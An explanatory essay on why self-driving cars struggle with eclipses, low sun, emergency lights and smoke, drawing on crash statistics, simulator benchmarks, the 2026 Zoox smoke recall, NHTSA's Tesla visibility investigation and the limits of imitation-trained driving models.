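Donald Redelmeier and John Staples, two Canadian medical researchers, counted the people involved in fatal crashes in the United States during the three days around the eclipse of 21 August 2017. They compared this count with the same days one week before and after. University of Toronto's *Solar eclipses associated with increased traffic fatalities* reports 741 people in the eclipse period, or 10.3 an hour, and 1,137 in the six comparison days, or 7.9 an hour. Redelmeier and Staples put the increase in risk at 31 percent and linked 46 extra deaths to the eclipse.

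Darkness does not seem to have caused most of the increase in fatal crashes. Lanese (2024), in *April 8 total solar eclipse could bring uptick in fatal car crashes*, reports that the risk fell below average during the hour of the eclipse, then rose to nearly 50 percent above average afterwards. In an interview, *Solar Eclipse Raises Risk of Fatal Traffic Accidents*, the researchers said that few of the crashes happened exactly on the path of totality. Most were two to four hours' drive away, and the risk doubled between six and seven in the evening, long after the light had returned. Redelmeier suggests that the causes were heavier traffic, unfamiliar routes, speeding, distraction, drink or drugs, and people watching from unsafe places by the road.

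Fewer crashes in that hour doesn't prove that driving in the dark was safe, though. Many people had presumably parked to watch, so there may simply have been fewer cars on the road. The study has no figures for miles driven in that hour, and it covers only fatal crashes.

Most of Redelmeier's causes would not affect a robotaxi's own driving, because it stays within a mapped area and can't be drunk. But it would share the road that evening with people who are tired, lost or in a hurry, so an operator that planned only for the minutes of darkness would be unprepared for the more dangerous part of the day.

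### Low sun and false lines

The Spanish eclipse of 2026 came just before sunset. According to Instituto Geográfico Nacional's *Total solar eclipse, August 12, 2026*, the sun stood 12 degrees above the horizon at A Coruña, 8 degrees at Burgos and 2 degrees at Palma. A car heading west out of Burgos would have faced a low sun, then 104 seconds of twilight, then a thin, bright crescent of sun in the same place. Low sun recurs every clear evening, far more often than a total eclipse, which a given town sees perhaps once in several lifetimes.

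Glare is difficult for cameras because a single exposure cannot suit both a very bright object and a dark one. In Fienberg's eclipse photographs, an exposure of 1/30 of a second captured the glowing ring around the hidden sun but turned the sky black. To show the sky roughly as it appeared to his eye, he had to combine 18 frames with exposures of up to 1.6 seconds. Car cameras can combine exposures too, but not such long ones, since a car at 30 mph covers 70 feet in 1.6 seconds.

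Strong light also scatters inside the lens and spreads a haze or coloured spots over the picture. Combining exposures does not remove this flare, because the stray light has already mixed with the light from the road. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's supervised system performs in poor visibility, including glare.

The sun can also mislead a car from behind or from the side, by casting shadows. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator for *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026). They built 94 scenes and added 14 kinds of misleading pattern, each at five levels of severity. The patterns included long shadows of fences and streetlights under a low sun, bright strips of sunlight between railing bars that closely resemble painted lane lines, and reflections on a wet road that hide the real lines. The team trained lane-finding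 networks on 40,000 clean images and tested them on about 50,000 images of the scenes with and without the patterns.

The lane networks' accuracy fell by 5.27 percent on average and by 7.20 percent for shadows, the worst category. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and falsely detected lanes, fell by 10.49 percent. Even small average drops matter, because a car can leave its lane after following a false line just once. When the team connected two complete driving systems to the simulator, including the open-source driver-assistance program OpenPilot, the patterns led to wrong decisions and simulated crashes. Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, whose scores for answering questions about the scenes fell by only about 2 percent. That result is not directly comparable with the lane networks' results, because describing a road mostly correctly is easier than locating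 the edge of a lane.

The test took place entirely in simulation, and the networks received only camera images. A robotaxi with a detailed map and lidar would have other evidence of where its lane is. Still, the test is a better guide to everyday risk than an eclipse, since fences cast long shadows whenever the sun is low.

Test images can also miss the hardest cases. GLARE, a public collection of photographs of traffic signs in sun glare, covers 41 classes of sign and four types of glare. But *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, found that the bright source in GLARE's images is mostly in the sky, not on the sign. A good score on GLARE therefore doesn't show that a network can read a sign with the sun directly behind it.

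### When the moon looks like an amber light

Direct sunlight can make a traffic light harder to read in two ways. If the sun is behind the signal, the sky may wash out the lamp. If the sun is behind the car, its light can reflect off an unlit lens and make it look lit. In both cases the software has less colour information to use.

*AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset for training driving models, includes a test of how well colour alone can identify a traffic light's signal. After locating a light, its software checks whether enough of the bright pixels inside the light's outline fall within a set range for red, yellow or green. The result matched human labels for 97.81 percent of 11,318 lights, leaving about 250 errors, most of which involved yellow. One likely reason is that the ranges for red and yellow overlap slightly. Another is that the rule accepts much paler colours as yellow than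 as red, so it can mistake a washed-out lamp for a yellow one. The rule was designed to label training images, not to drive a car, but a commercial system also has to distinguish the three colours in poor light.

A low moon is also a pale yellow disc. In 2021 a Tesla owner shared a video that appears to show his car's display repeatedly drawing a yellow traffic light where the moon was, over the road. Like Weedman's billboard video, it doesn't show how common the mistake is. A colour rule like the one in *AnchorReasoning* could not have prevented the mistake, because it only decides which colour a traffic light is showing after an earlier step has identified the object as a traffic light.

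It is hard to tell the moon from a traffic light in a single camera frame. The moon is about half a degree wide in the sky, and a standard 12-inch signal lamp looks the same width from about 115 feet, a distance at which a car should already be reacting to it. The car can tell them apart after moving for a second or two. At 30 mph, it halves its distance to a real lamp in 1.3 seconds, so the lamp doubles in apparent width and moves towards the top of the picture, while the moon stays the same size and in the same direction. Lidar gives a further check, because the housing of a traffic light reflects a laser pulse and the moon is far out of range.

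A car could also use a map of traffic signals to rule out the moon as a signal, but the map wouldn't help it decide what to do when a power cut leaves the mapped signals dark. Human drivers know that the moon exists, so they don't need any of these checks.

### Flashing lights that hide a car

Emergency lights, which are meant to make a vehicle easier to notice, can make it harder for a camera system to detect. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue flashing lights. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the next 15. The team then ran the video through four widely used object detectors, which give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1.

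With the lights off, the scores for the parked car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they fell below 0.4 at times. One detector gave the car 0.98 in a frame without the lights and 0.03 in a frame with them. Software normally discards any object that scores below a set threshold, so at 0.03 the self-driving car would not register the parked car.

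The team traced the swings to the flashing lights. In a separate test with a blue light, a light sensor measured about 1.3 flashes a second, and the detectors' scores rose and fell at the same rate. A car at 60 mph travels about 68 feet between flashes. Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, did not make up for the losses. One detector scored the car below 0.4 in 20 percent of frames with red and blue lights, but the loss was marginal with blue lights alone.

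The effect was strongest in the dark. Feldman and colleagues made ten recordings of another car with flashing lights as daylight faded, and one detector's lowest score fell from 0.95 in bright sun to 0.59 in darkness. This is one way an eclipse could matter in practice, because police line the roads on such days and their lights would flash in deep twilight for a few minutes.

Feldman and colleagues began with 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, but they do not claim to have explained the crashes. They had no access to Tesla's own detector, and the four they used are general-purpose networks not trained specifically for driving. Investigators had already named driver distraction as a main cause. NHTSA told the team that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances, which supports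 the general concern.

Existing software for removing flare made the pictures look better but barely helped the detectors. The team instead ran each original frame through the original detector and a cleaned-up copy through a second detector trained on emergency lights at night, then combined the results. For two of the detectors, this raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest by 0.33, and it was fast enough for live video. Lidar would help more directly because it measures the body of the parked vehicle regardless of its lights.

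But better detection would solve only part of the problem. The driverless cars in NHTSA's July 2026 letter also failed to respond to flashing lights, and most robotaxis carry lidar, so some of those cars may well have detected the fire engine but not inferred that they should stay away from it.

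## What happens when smoke hides the road?

Smoke can hide a fire engine, its flashing lights and the road all at once. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered such smoke in Las Vegas (Quartz, 2026). According to Zoox's recall report to NHTSA, heavy smoke obscured an active fire scene that nobody had yet closed off with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote assistant, which Zoox calls a "teleguidance tactician", then guided the car as it reversed, after which the emergency crew placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

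Quartz writes that the employee took remote control of the car, but the recall report mentions only guidance. A car reversing under guidance still has to find its way with the sensors and software that took it into the smoke, while a remote driver would have to steer using camera images of that smoke. Either way, the help had to be remote, because Zoox's robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals and a firefighter could not have climbed in and driven the car away.

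### What Zoox told the regulator

Zoox promised new software in the recall report it filed on 8 July. In a revision on 16 July, it told NHTSA that it had released the software to all 105 cars the day before, 25 days after the event. Its account of the fire scene is the same in both versions.

The two versions also differ on when Zoox temporarily strengthened its existing precautions against driving near active fires. The first version lists this among Zoox's actions between 22 June and 8 July. The revision dates it to after Zoox's safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July. Both can be true if Zoox acted on 7 or 8 July, but then the fleet went more than two weeks after the fire with only the old precautions, which had not kept the car away on 20 June. Zoox does not describe the precautions. They might, for example, use a city's fire dispatches to route cars around a burning building.

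Zoox wrote that it had investigated the root cause and discussed it with NHTSA, but it left the report's cause field blank both times. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the car's software missed the smoke or detected it but had no suitable response. An engineer would fix the first fault in the perception software and the second in the planning software.

Zoox has given conflicting descriptions of whether its cars could detect and respond to heavy smoke before the software update. Its recall report says the update "enhances existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke". In a statement carried by TTNews, Zoox said the cars could already detect emergency scenes and that the update was "adding the ability" to handle heavy smoke in some cases. The report implies that the cars could already detect heavy smoke, but unreliably, while the statement implies that they may not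 have been able to do so at all. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), is compatible with both.

Zoox also told NHTSA that this was the only event of its kind it had experienced. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the recalled software had been on the road for 58 days, in at most 105 cars, and had probably met very few burning buildings. One failure would suggest a fairly robust system if the cars had met heavy smoke 1,000 times, but not if they had met it twice. Zoox has not published the number of encounters. Its search for similar events may also have missed some, since a car that drives through smoke without detecting it might leave nothing unusual in its records.

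### How smoke affects a camera

Smoke is a cloud of tiny particles that absorb some of the light that hits them and scatter the rest in other directions. If the smoke is evenly spread, every metre of it removes the same fraction of the remaining light. The fraction left after a distance $d$ is

$$T = e^{-\sigma d}$$

where $\sigma$, the extinction coefficient, measures how thick the smoke is.

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5 percent of its contrast with the background. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, this coefficient is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. A visibility of 30 metres gives $\sigma \approx 0.1$ per metre.

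Smoke reduces contrast in a camera's picture by blocking some of the light from objects before it reaches the lens and by scattering daylight into the lens, which adds a grey haze to the picture. At night the car's own headlights add to the haze. A longer exposure doesn't help, because it brightens the haze as much as the object behind it.

### How smoke affects lidar

Smoke weakens a lidar's signal more than a camera's because the lidar pulse must pass through the smoke twice, on the way out and on the way back. For a target at distance $R$, the fraction of the pulse that survives is $e^{-2\sigma R}$. In smoke with a visibility of 30 metres, this is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25 percent, for a target 30 metres away. The table compares the two sensors in the same smoke.

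| Distance to the object | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar pulse left after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 61% | 37% |
| 10 m | 37% | 14% |
| 20 m | 14% | 1.8% |
| 30 m | 5% | 0.25% |

A lidar does not need the whole pulse, of course, and it can pick up very faint echoes. The loss still shortens its range drastically. Even in clear air, the echo from a large object weakens with the square of the distance, so the signal in smoke is proportional to

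$$\frac{e^{-2\sigma R}}{R^2}$$

Suppose a lidar can barely detect a dark car 200 metres away in clear air. In this smoke, it could detect the same car only up to about 22 metres away. A lidar ten times as sensitive would reach more than 600 metres in clear air but only about 30 in the smoke. Better hardware therefore adds very little range in thick smoke.

These figures assume that smoke weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light. But lidar uses near-infrared light (*Self-driving cars face a cloudy future*, Physics Today, 2019), and the extinction coefficient varies with wavelength. Fog droplets are usually large compared with both wavelengths and scatter them about equally. Many smoke particles are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre and scatter near-infrared light less than visible light. If the coefficient for the laser were half as large, about 5 percent of the pulse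 would come back from 30 metres, 20 times the earlier figure. So a lidar may do better in smoke than in fog that looks as thick to a person. However, a fire scene often has steam as well, from the water firefighters spray on the flames.

Smoke reflects some of the laser light back to the lidar, an effect engineers call backscatter. A lidar measures distance by timing the echo. If the smoke returns a stronger echo than the fire engine behind it, and the software keeps only the strongest one, the car records a point in the smoke instead of on the fire engine. Thousands of these points can look like a wall, and the car may brake hard.

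Engineers can filter these points out, since echoes from smoke tend to be weak and to drift. But the filter leaves nothing in their place. A pulse fired down an empty street may also return no echo, so software that treats missing points as open road will register the space where the fire engine is standing as empty. To avoid both mistakes, the software has to mark the space behind the smoke as unknown, and the planner has to drive as if something might be there.

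Zoox's car braked hard and tried to swerve, which is consistent with detecting either a wall that wasn't there or a real obstacle very late. The public record doesn't contain enough detail to tell which happened.

### Why radar is not enough

Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times the size of a smoke particle, so they pass through smoke with almost no loss. But long waves also blur the picture. A radar beam's angular width is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a 10-centimetre antenna, that is 0.04 radians, which makes the beam 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres. A lidar beam a tenth of a degree wide covers about 5 centimetres at that distance. Two firefighters standing shoulder to shoulder could merge into one radar echo, and a hose lying flat on the road might reflect too little to be detected.

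Radar is good at picking out moving objects because it measures their speed from the Doppler shift, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something moving. A parked fire engine is stationary, like the kerb and the signposts, so its speed doesn't set it apart from them. Designers sometimes make the software ignore stationary echoes so that the car won't brake for every manhole cover or overhead sign, but the software may then ignore the fire engine too. A robotaxi that keeps those echoes could use radar to detect something large ahead, which is a good reason to stop, but it would need more information to steer between hoses and people.

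There are few public measurements of how complete commercial cars perform in smoke. Companies often have researchers sign nondisclosure agreements that stop them from sharing performance results. Physics Today describes a driverless shuttle in Denver whose sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain during a 2019 trial, but that was an early vehicle in different conditions. The calculations above show why heavy smoke is difficult for every car with cameras and lidar, but we can't use them to rank one company's car against another's.

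### How fast is too fast?

A car should be able to stop within the distance that its sensors cover. If it travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and then brakes at a rate $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can safely travel at up to 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph, when visibility is 30 metres. It covers 7.5 metres while it reacts and 22.5 while it brakes. If it relies on the lidar from the earlier example, which has a range of 22 metres, the limit falls to about 28 mph. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react should do no more than about 25 mph in the same visibility.

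These speeds are compatible with city driving, so a robotaxi there can simply slow down if it recognizes how little of the road it can detect. On a freeway, a car that enters the same smoke at 65 mph needs 99 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry comes into range at 30 metres, the car hits it at about 59 mph, because it travels half of those 30 metres before it starts braking.

Fire smoke also rarely spreads evenly. It may hang across a street in a plume with clear air on either side, so a car's visibility can drop from hundreds of metres to almost none within a second. A car that limited its speed based only on present visibility would slow down too late. The planner has to treat the front of the plume as the end of the known road and slow the car before it gets there.

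Stopping inside the smoke is also dangerous. A stop is the usual minimal risk condition, but a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle that the next driver can't see. It is much better to stop or turn off the road while the air is still clear.

### Human drivers in smoke and fog

People make these mistakes too. In January 2012, fog and smoke from a brush fire covered Interstate 75 near Gainesville, Florida, and 11 people died in a series of collisions. The highway patrol had closed the road earlier that night and then reopened it. In October 2023, fog mixed with smoke from marsh fires led to pile-ups on Interstate 55 in Louisiana that involved more than 150 vehicles and killed at least seven people.

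Those disasters weaken the claim that any ordinary driver handles smoke correctly. Drivers may know they can't see and still go too fast, perhaps because they expect the smoke to clear soon or fear being hit from behind if they brake. A fleet of cars that always obeyed the stopping-distance formula might do considerably better on a smoky road.

However, the Zoox car was at a fire scene on a road with several lanes, not in a chain of freeway traffic. Most people who came upon thick smoke there would probably have suspected a fire and held back, though nobody has measured how many would have driven in. Human drivers' advantage over the car is therefore clearer in understanding what smoke means than in choosing a speed in it.

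### Knowing what smoke means

A car with a sensor that saw perfectly through smoke might still drive into a fire scene. It would detect a road, parked trucks, a few people and a long flat object on the ground, and it could plan a path between the trucks and over the object, which is a fire hose. Driving over a charged hose can damage it or interrupt the water supply, and a firefighter watching a burning roof may step backwards into the road. To stay out, the car needs to recognize that smoke suggests a fire and that fire crews need the whole street.

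A Waymo in Los Angeles seems to have failed at this second task, and poor visibility was not the obvious cause. According to KABC's *Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood* (2025), the car took a wrong turn on Melrose Avenue in the last days of December 2025, passed road flares and entered an area the fire department had blocked. It apparently had at least one passenger. Witnesses said it stayed for about 10 minutes before making a U-turn and leaving.

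KABC's short report mentions no smoke in the car's way, and flares burn brightly, so a camera could probably have detected them. A sensor that penetrates smoke would therefore not obviously have helped. The car may have detected the flares but failed to treat them as a barrier, or it may have classed them as harmless points of light. A remote assistant may also have approved the route. The report summarizes witness accounts and includes no explanation from Waymo, so it can't show which of these happened.

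Even a car that never enters the smoke can obstruct a fire crew. Shepardson (2026), in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, mentions local reports from Dallas that in late May a Waymo partly blocked the route of fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building. It would have helped to anticipate that the trucks would need to get through. Morrison's July letter to the developers covers both kinds of failure.

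It is hard to train a network to recognize smoke and have the car turn away, because cities are full of harmless clouds. Steam rises from manholes, lorries blow out exhaust, and restaurants vent their kitchens into the street. A car that stopped for all of them would block traffic many times a day and might hold up the fire engines it was supposed to avoid.

Engineers also have to choose how high a detection score must be before the car reacts. Raising the threshold lets the car drive through steam but makes it more likely to enter real smoke, and lowering it does the reverse. Other evidence can help distinguish steam from smoke. Grey vapour from a manhole on a cold morning, with traffic flowing through it, is probably steam, while black smoke from an upstairs window, with people standing in the road and looking up, probably comes from a fire. Human drivers combine these clues easily, and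 the combination matters more than the exact appearance of the cloud.

Fire dispatchers could also send the address of each call to robotaxi operators, so that the cars could avoid the street without interpreting any smoke. This would work poorly in the first minutes of a fire, when the dispatcher has an imprecise address or no call at all. The crew in Las Vegas had not yet put out its cones, so even a system that reliably responded to cones would not have helped.

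### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A car can also fail because it does not recognize that its sensors are impaired. NHTSA has been investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving since October 2024. The agency opened the case after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to its opening document. A Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian in one crash, and an injury was reported in another.

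Tesla used both radar and cameras until mid-2021, when it began to move to cameras alone. It then added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer cover the road properly and warn the driver. The suspected defect is in this software. NHTSA accepts that cameras may not work in thick fog, but expects the car to alert the driver in time.

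By March 2026 the agency had found nine crashes, including the fatal one. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes reviewed failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

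The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation that can lead to a recall. NHTSA estimates in the opening document for this stage that 3,203,754 vehicles are involved, up from 2,410,002 in the first stage, partly because it added the 2025 and 2026 model years. The estimate includes cars that have the system, whether or not it has failed. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

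Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the system has driven in fog or glare. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. The investigation is good evidence that the warnings have failed several times, but it doesn't establish how often they fail or whether the cameras do worse than a human driver in the same fog.

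Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare.

A more sensitive camera may help with glare, but smoke and fog limit how much farther it can see. In the earlier example, with a visibility of 30 metres, a camera that could use a contrast ten times fainter would see about 23 metres farther, which is useful on a city street but far too little on a freeway.

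On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, the agency asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, and the greatest at which it can identify it, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The public lacks these measurements, and they could stay private because Tesla may ask the agency to keep parts of its answer confidential. None of the descriptions of the nine crashes mentions smoke, but the request shows that the agency regards smoke as part of the same problem.

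Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not reproduce the document, and the title alone is not enough to infer its argument.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. A possible defence is that people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but a driver who is looking away from the screen will miss a silent yellow message. The nine crash reports suggest that some drivers did not realize the system had reached its limits. Tesla's publicity may have added to the misunderstanding. The letter quotes a company post that the supervised system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a statement by Elon Musk,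 Tesla's chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions".

Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. The investigation had no reported outcome by mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reviewed it. The article also describes a driver who said his Tesla failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog, and that he swerved at the last moment as a train passed. This is one man's account, though it resembles the pattern NHTSA is examining.

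In November Tesla began to release version 15 of the software to a small group of owners, promising "more natural speed handling" in bad weather, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). That could mean either that the car slows down earlier in fog or that it slows down less, and the announcement includes no figures to show which.

NHTSA's case covers the supervised system, in which a timely alert gives a person the chance to brake. A driverless car has nobody to alert, so its planner has to slow the car when the software detects that the cameras can no longer see the road. If the software fails to detect this, the car continues at full speed.

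## Why does a driving model act with confidence in a scene it has never seen?

A trained driving policy produces a path for every input, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. Ordinary training doesn't give it a way to abstain, so engineers have to add one separately, as Tesla tried to do with its degradation detection software.

Many driving policies learn by imitation. Engineers collect recordings that pair what the sensors detected, $x$, with the path an expert driver then took, $y$. The network assigns a probability $q(y \mid x; \theta)$ to each possible path, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training sets these parameters to make the expert's paths as probable as possible:

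$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_i \log q(y_i \mid x_i; \theta)$$

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) uses this formulation. The sum covers only recorded scenes, so if no recording includes a burning building, nothing in the sum penalizes a path into the smoke. The network still assigns probabilities to paths in such a scene, but they are a by-product of fitting other scenes.

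Training a model on recordings of good driving can make this worse. Careful drivers stay out of fire scenes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to leave one. Careful drivers also rarely drift towards the kerb, so a network may have little to imitate once its own small steering errors take it there.

### Shortcuts

Imitation training can also reward a network for taking the right action for the wrong reason. Suppose in every recording of roadworks, a warning sign stands in front of the blocked lane and the expert changes lanes. A network that reacts to the sign produces the same paths as one that reacts to the blockage, so training does not favor either one. Researchers call reliance on a cue like the sign a shortcut.

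In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) found shortcuts of this kind in models tested in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. TransFuser++, a model that uses a camera and lidar, scored 33 out of 100 at standard construction sites and 0 after the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 had a different shortcut, and its score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones but left the sign. PlanT receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor vision can't explain its failure.

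### How an unknown object gets a score of 95 percent

The usual confidence score measures how well one known class fits an object compared with the other known classes, not whether the object belongs to any of them. The score can therefore be high for an unfamiliar object, and a car designed to slow down only when the score is low would not slow down.

Imagine a network that sorts objects into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones. It computes a raw score $z$ for each class and converts the four scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

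$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A loose horse now stands in the road, and no training image contained a horse. It is upright and has legs, so the network gives "pedestrian" a raw score of 5 and each of the other classes a 1. The probability for "pedestrian" is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3e^1} \approx \frac{148.4}{156.6} \approx 0.95$$

The network classifies the horse as a pedestrian with 95 percent confidence. The four class probabilities must add up to 1, so there is no probability left for "none of these". Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. An image of a real pedestrian that scored 12 for "pedestrian" and 8 for each of the other classes would get the same 95 percent, although the match is much stronger. If an odd image happened to have raw scores twice as high as the horse's, the confidence would rise to 99.9 percent.

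Mistaking a horse for a pedestrian may be harmless, because the car should stop for both. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed a similar error in HiP-AD, another driving model, which was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs. But the models often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles.

An "other" class helps only to the extent that its training examples resemble what the car later encounters. Many detectors instead score each class separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. An unknown object can then score low on every class, and the software discards it.

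Engineers can also calibrate a model, so that answers with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. But calibration on one set of images can fail on others. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on driving images with artificial glare, fog, blur and lens obstructions. On one set of questions about street scenes in Boston and Singapore, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by almost a third, from 42.1 to 29.5 percent. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92 percent on the clean images to 93 percent in glare.

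Qwen's drop was the largest in that test. Fog barely affected its accuracy, and one driving-specific model did slightly better with glare than without. The glare was a bright patch that software placed at random in the picture, so we can't use these figures to predict the effect of real sun.

### Familiar roads with one thing changed

Most tests of driving models would miss a model's reliance on a shortcut because the test scenes contain the same cue as the training scenes. Researchers commonly train models on the same CARLA scenarios they later test them on, so a model can score well by memorizing those scenarios. Gerstenecker and colleagues built Fail2Drive to measure how much scores drop when the scene changes.

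The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres, in one large simulated town. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination. The first contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the second changes one thing about it, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or parking a car at an odd angle. If a model succeeds on the first and fails on the second, the change is very probably the reason. There are 17 kinds of altered scenario, and the rules forbid training on them. The test is closed-loop, so the model's steering and braking determine what its sensors detect next.

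The team ran seven trained models three times each:

| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
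| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The average success rate fell from 63 to 48 percent, and the average relative fall was 22.8 percent. PlanT and SimLingo did best on the familiar routes but declined the most on the altered ones, while TransFuser++ moved from third place to first. A ranking based on familiar scenarios is therefore a poor guide to which model will perform best in new ones.

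A rule-based driver succeeded on 95.3 percent of the altered routes, so nearly all of them could be driven. However, it received exact object positions, and the team had extended its rules to cover these scenarios, so its score doesn't show that hand-written rules generalize better than trained models do.

Performance depended heavily on what the change required the car to do. For the four strongest models, a combined score for success and rule-following fell by only 7.2 percent when the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. The score fell by about 34 percent when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54 percent when it had to do something rarely demonstrated in training, such as wait at a completely blocked road.

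The worst result came from a wall across the road, which in four of five cases displayed a full-size picture of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a car in it. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although it uses lidar, which measures distance and can't be fooled by a printed picture. In a different scene, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed. A better sensor would not have prevented that collision, because the policy had not learned to stop for a vehicle the model had already detected.

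CARLA's graphics are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to real roads. The models come from research groups, not robotaxi companies, and a commercial car may have a separate emergency brake that stops it for any solid object. The experiment is good evidence that imitation can produce shortcuts and that ordinary benchmarks can hide them, but it doesn't measure how many shortcuts remain in a Waymo or a Tesla.

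The problem is older than these models. In 2020, Filos and colleagues trained several methods in a simulated town without roundabouts. Two of them had achieved almost 100 percent success in the standard CARLA test but completed only 8 and 20 percent of trips through roundabouts without an infraction.

### How a car might detect that a scene is new

Filos and colleagues proposed comparing the outputs of several networks, known as an ensemble. Each network learns the same task from a slightly different sample of the recordings. They all have to fit the recorded scenes, so they tend to agree there, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. The team measured disagreement as the variance of the log-probabilities that the networks assign to the same path:

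$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\left[\log q(y \mid x; \theta_k)\right]$$

In this example with invented numbers, three networks score two possible paths at a smoky junction. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Path | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −1 | −7 | −1 | −3 | −7 | 8 |
| Slow and stop | −3.1 | −3.2 | −3.3 | −3.2 | −3.3 | under 0.01 |

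A planner that uses the average score drives on, because two networks score that path very highly. A planner that uses each path's lowest score stops, because network B rates driving on as extremely unlikely for an expert. The high variance in the first path's scores is itself a warning.

Filos and colleagues tried both rules at the roundabouts. The planner that used the lowest score succeeded on 42 percent of trips and the one that used the average on 38 percent, while a similar method with a single network succeeded on 20 percent. Even the better planner failed more than half the time. For each method, the team also collected 50 scenes that had ended in a crash and checked the warning signal four seconds before the crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, unlike the single network's own probability.

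An ensemble can't detect a shortcut that all its networks share. If every recording of roadworks includes a warning sign, all the networks may learn to rely on the sign and then agree on the wrong answer when it is missing. Running several networks also takes more computing power, which is limited in a car.

Another method measures how far a scene is from the training data. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. Engineers can store the average $\mu$ of these features over the training set and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. The distance of a new image with features $f$ is then

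$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If a feature that tracks contrast averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and a smoky image gives 25, the distance is 5 and the software can raise an alarm. The method suits smoke, but it would probably miss an 85 mph sign on a residential street or darkness at noon, because both can look ordinary in a single image.

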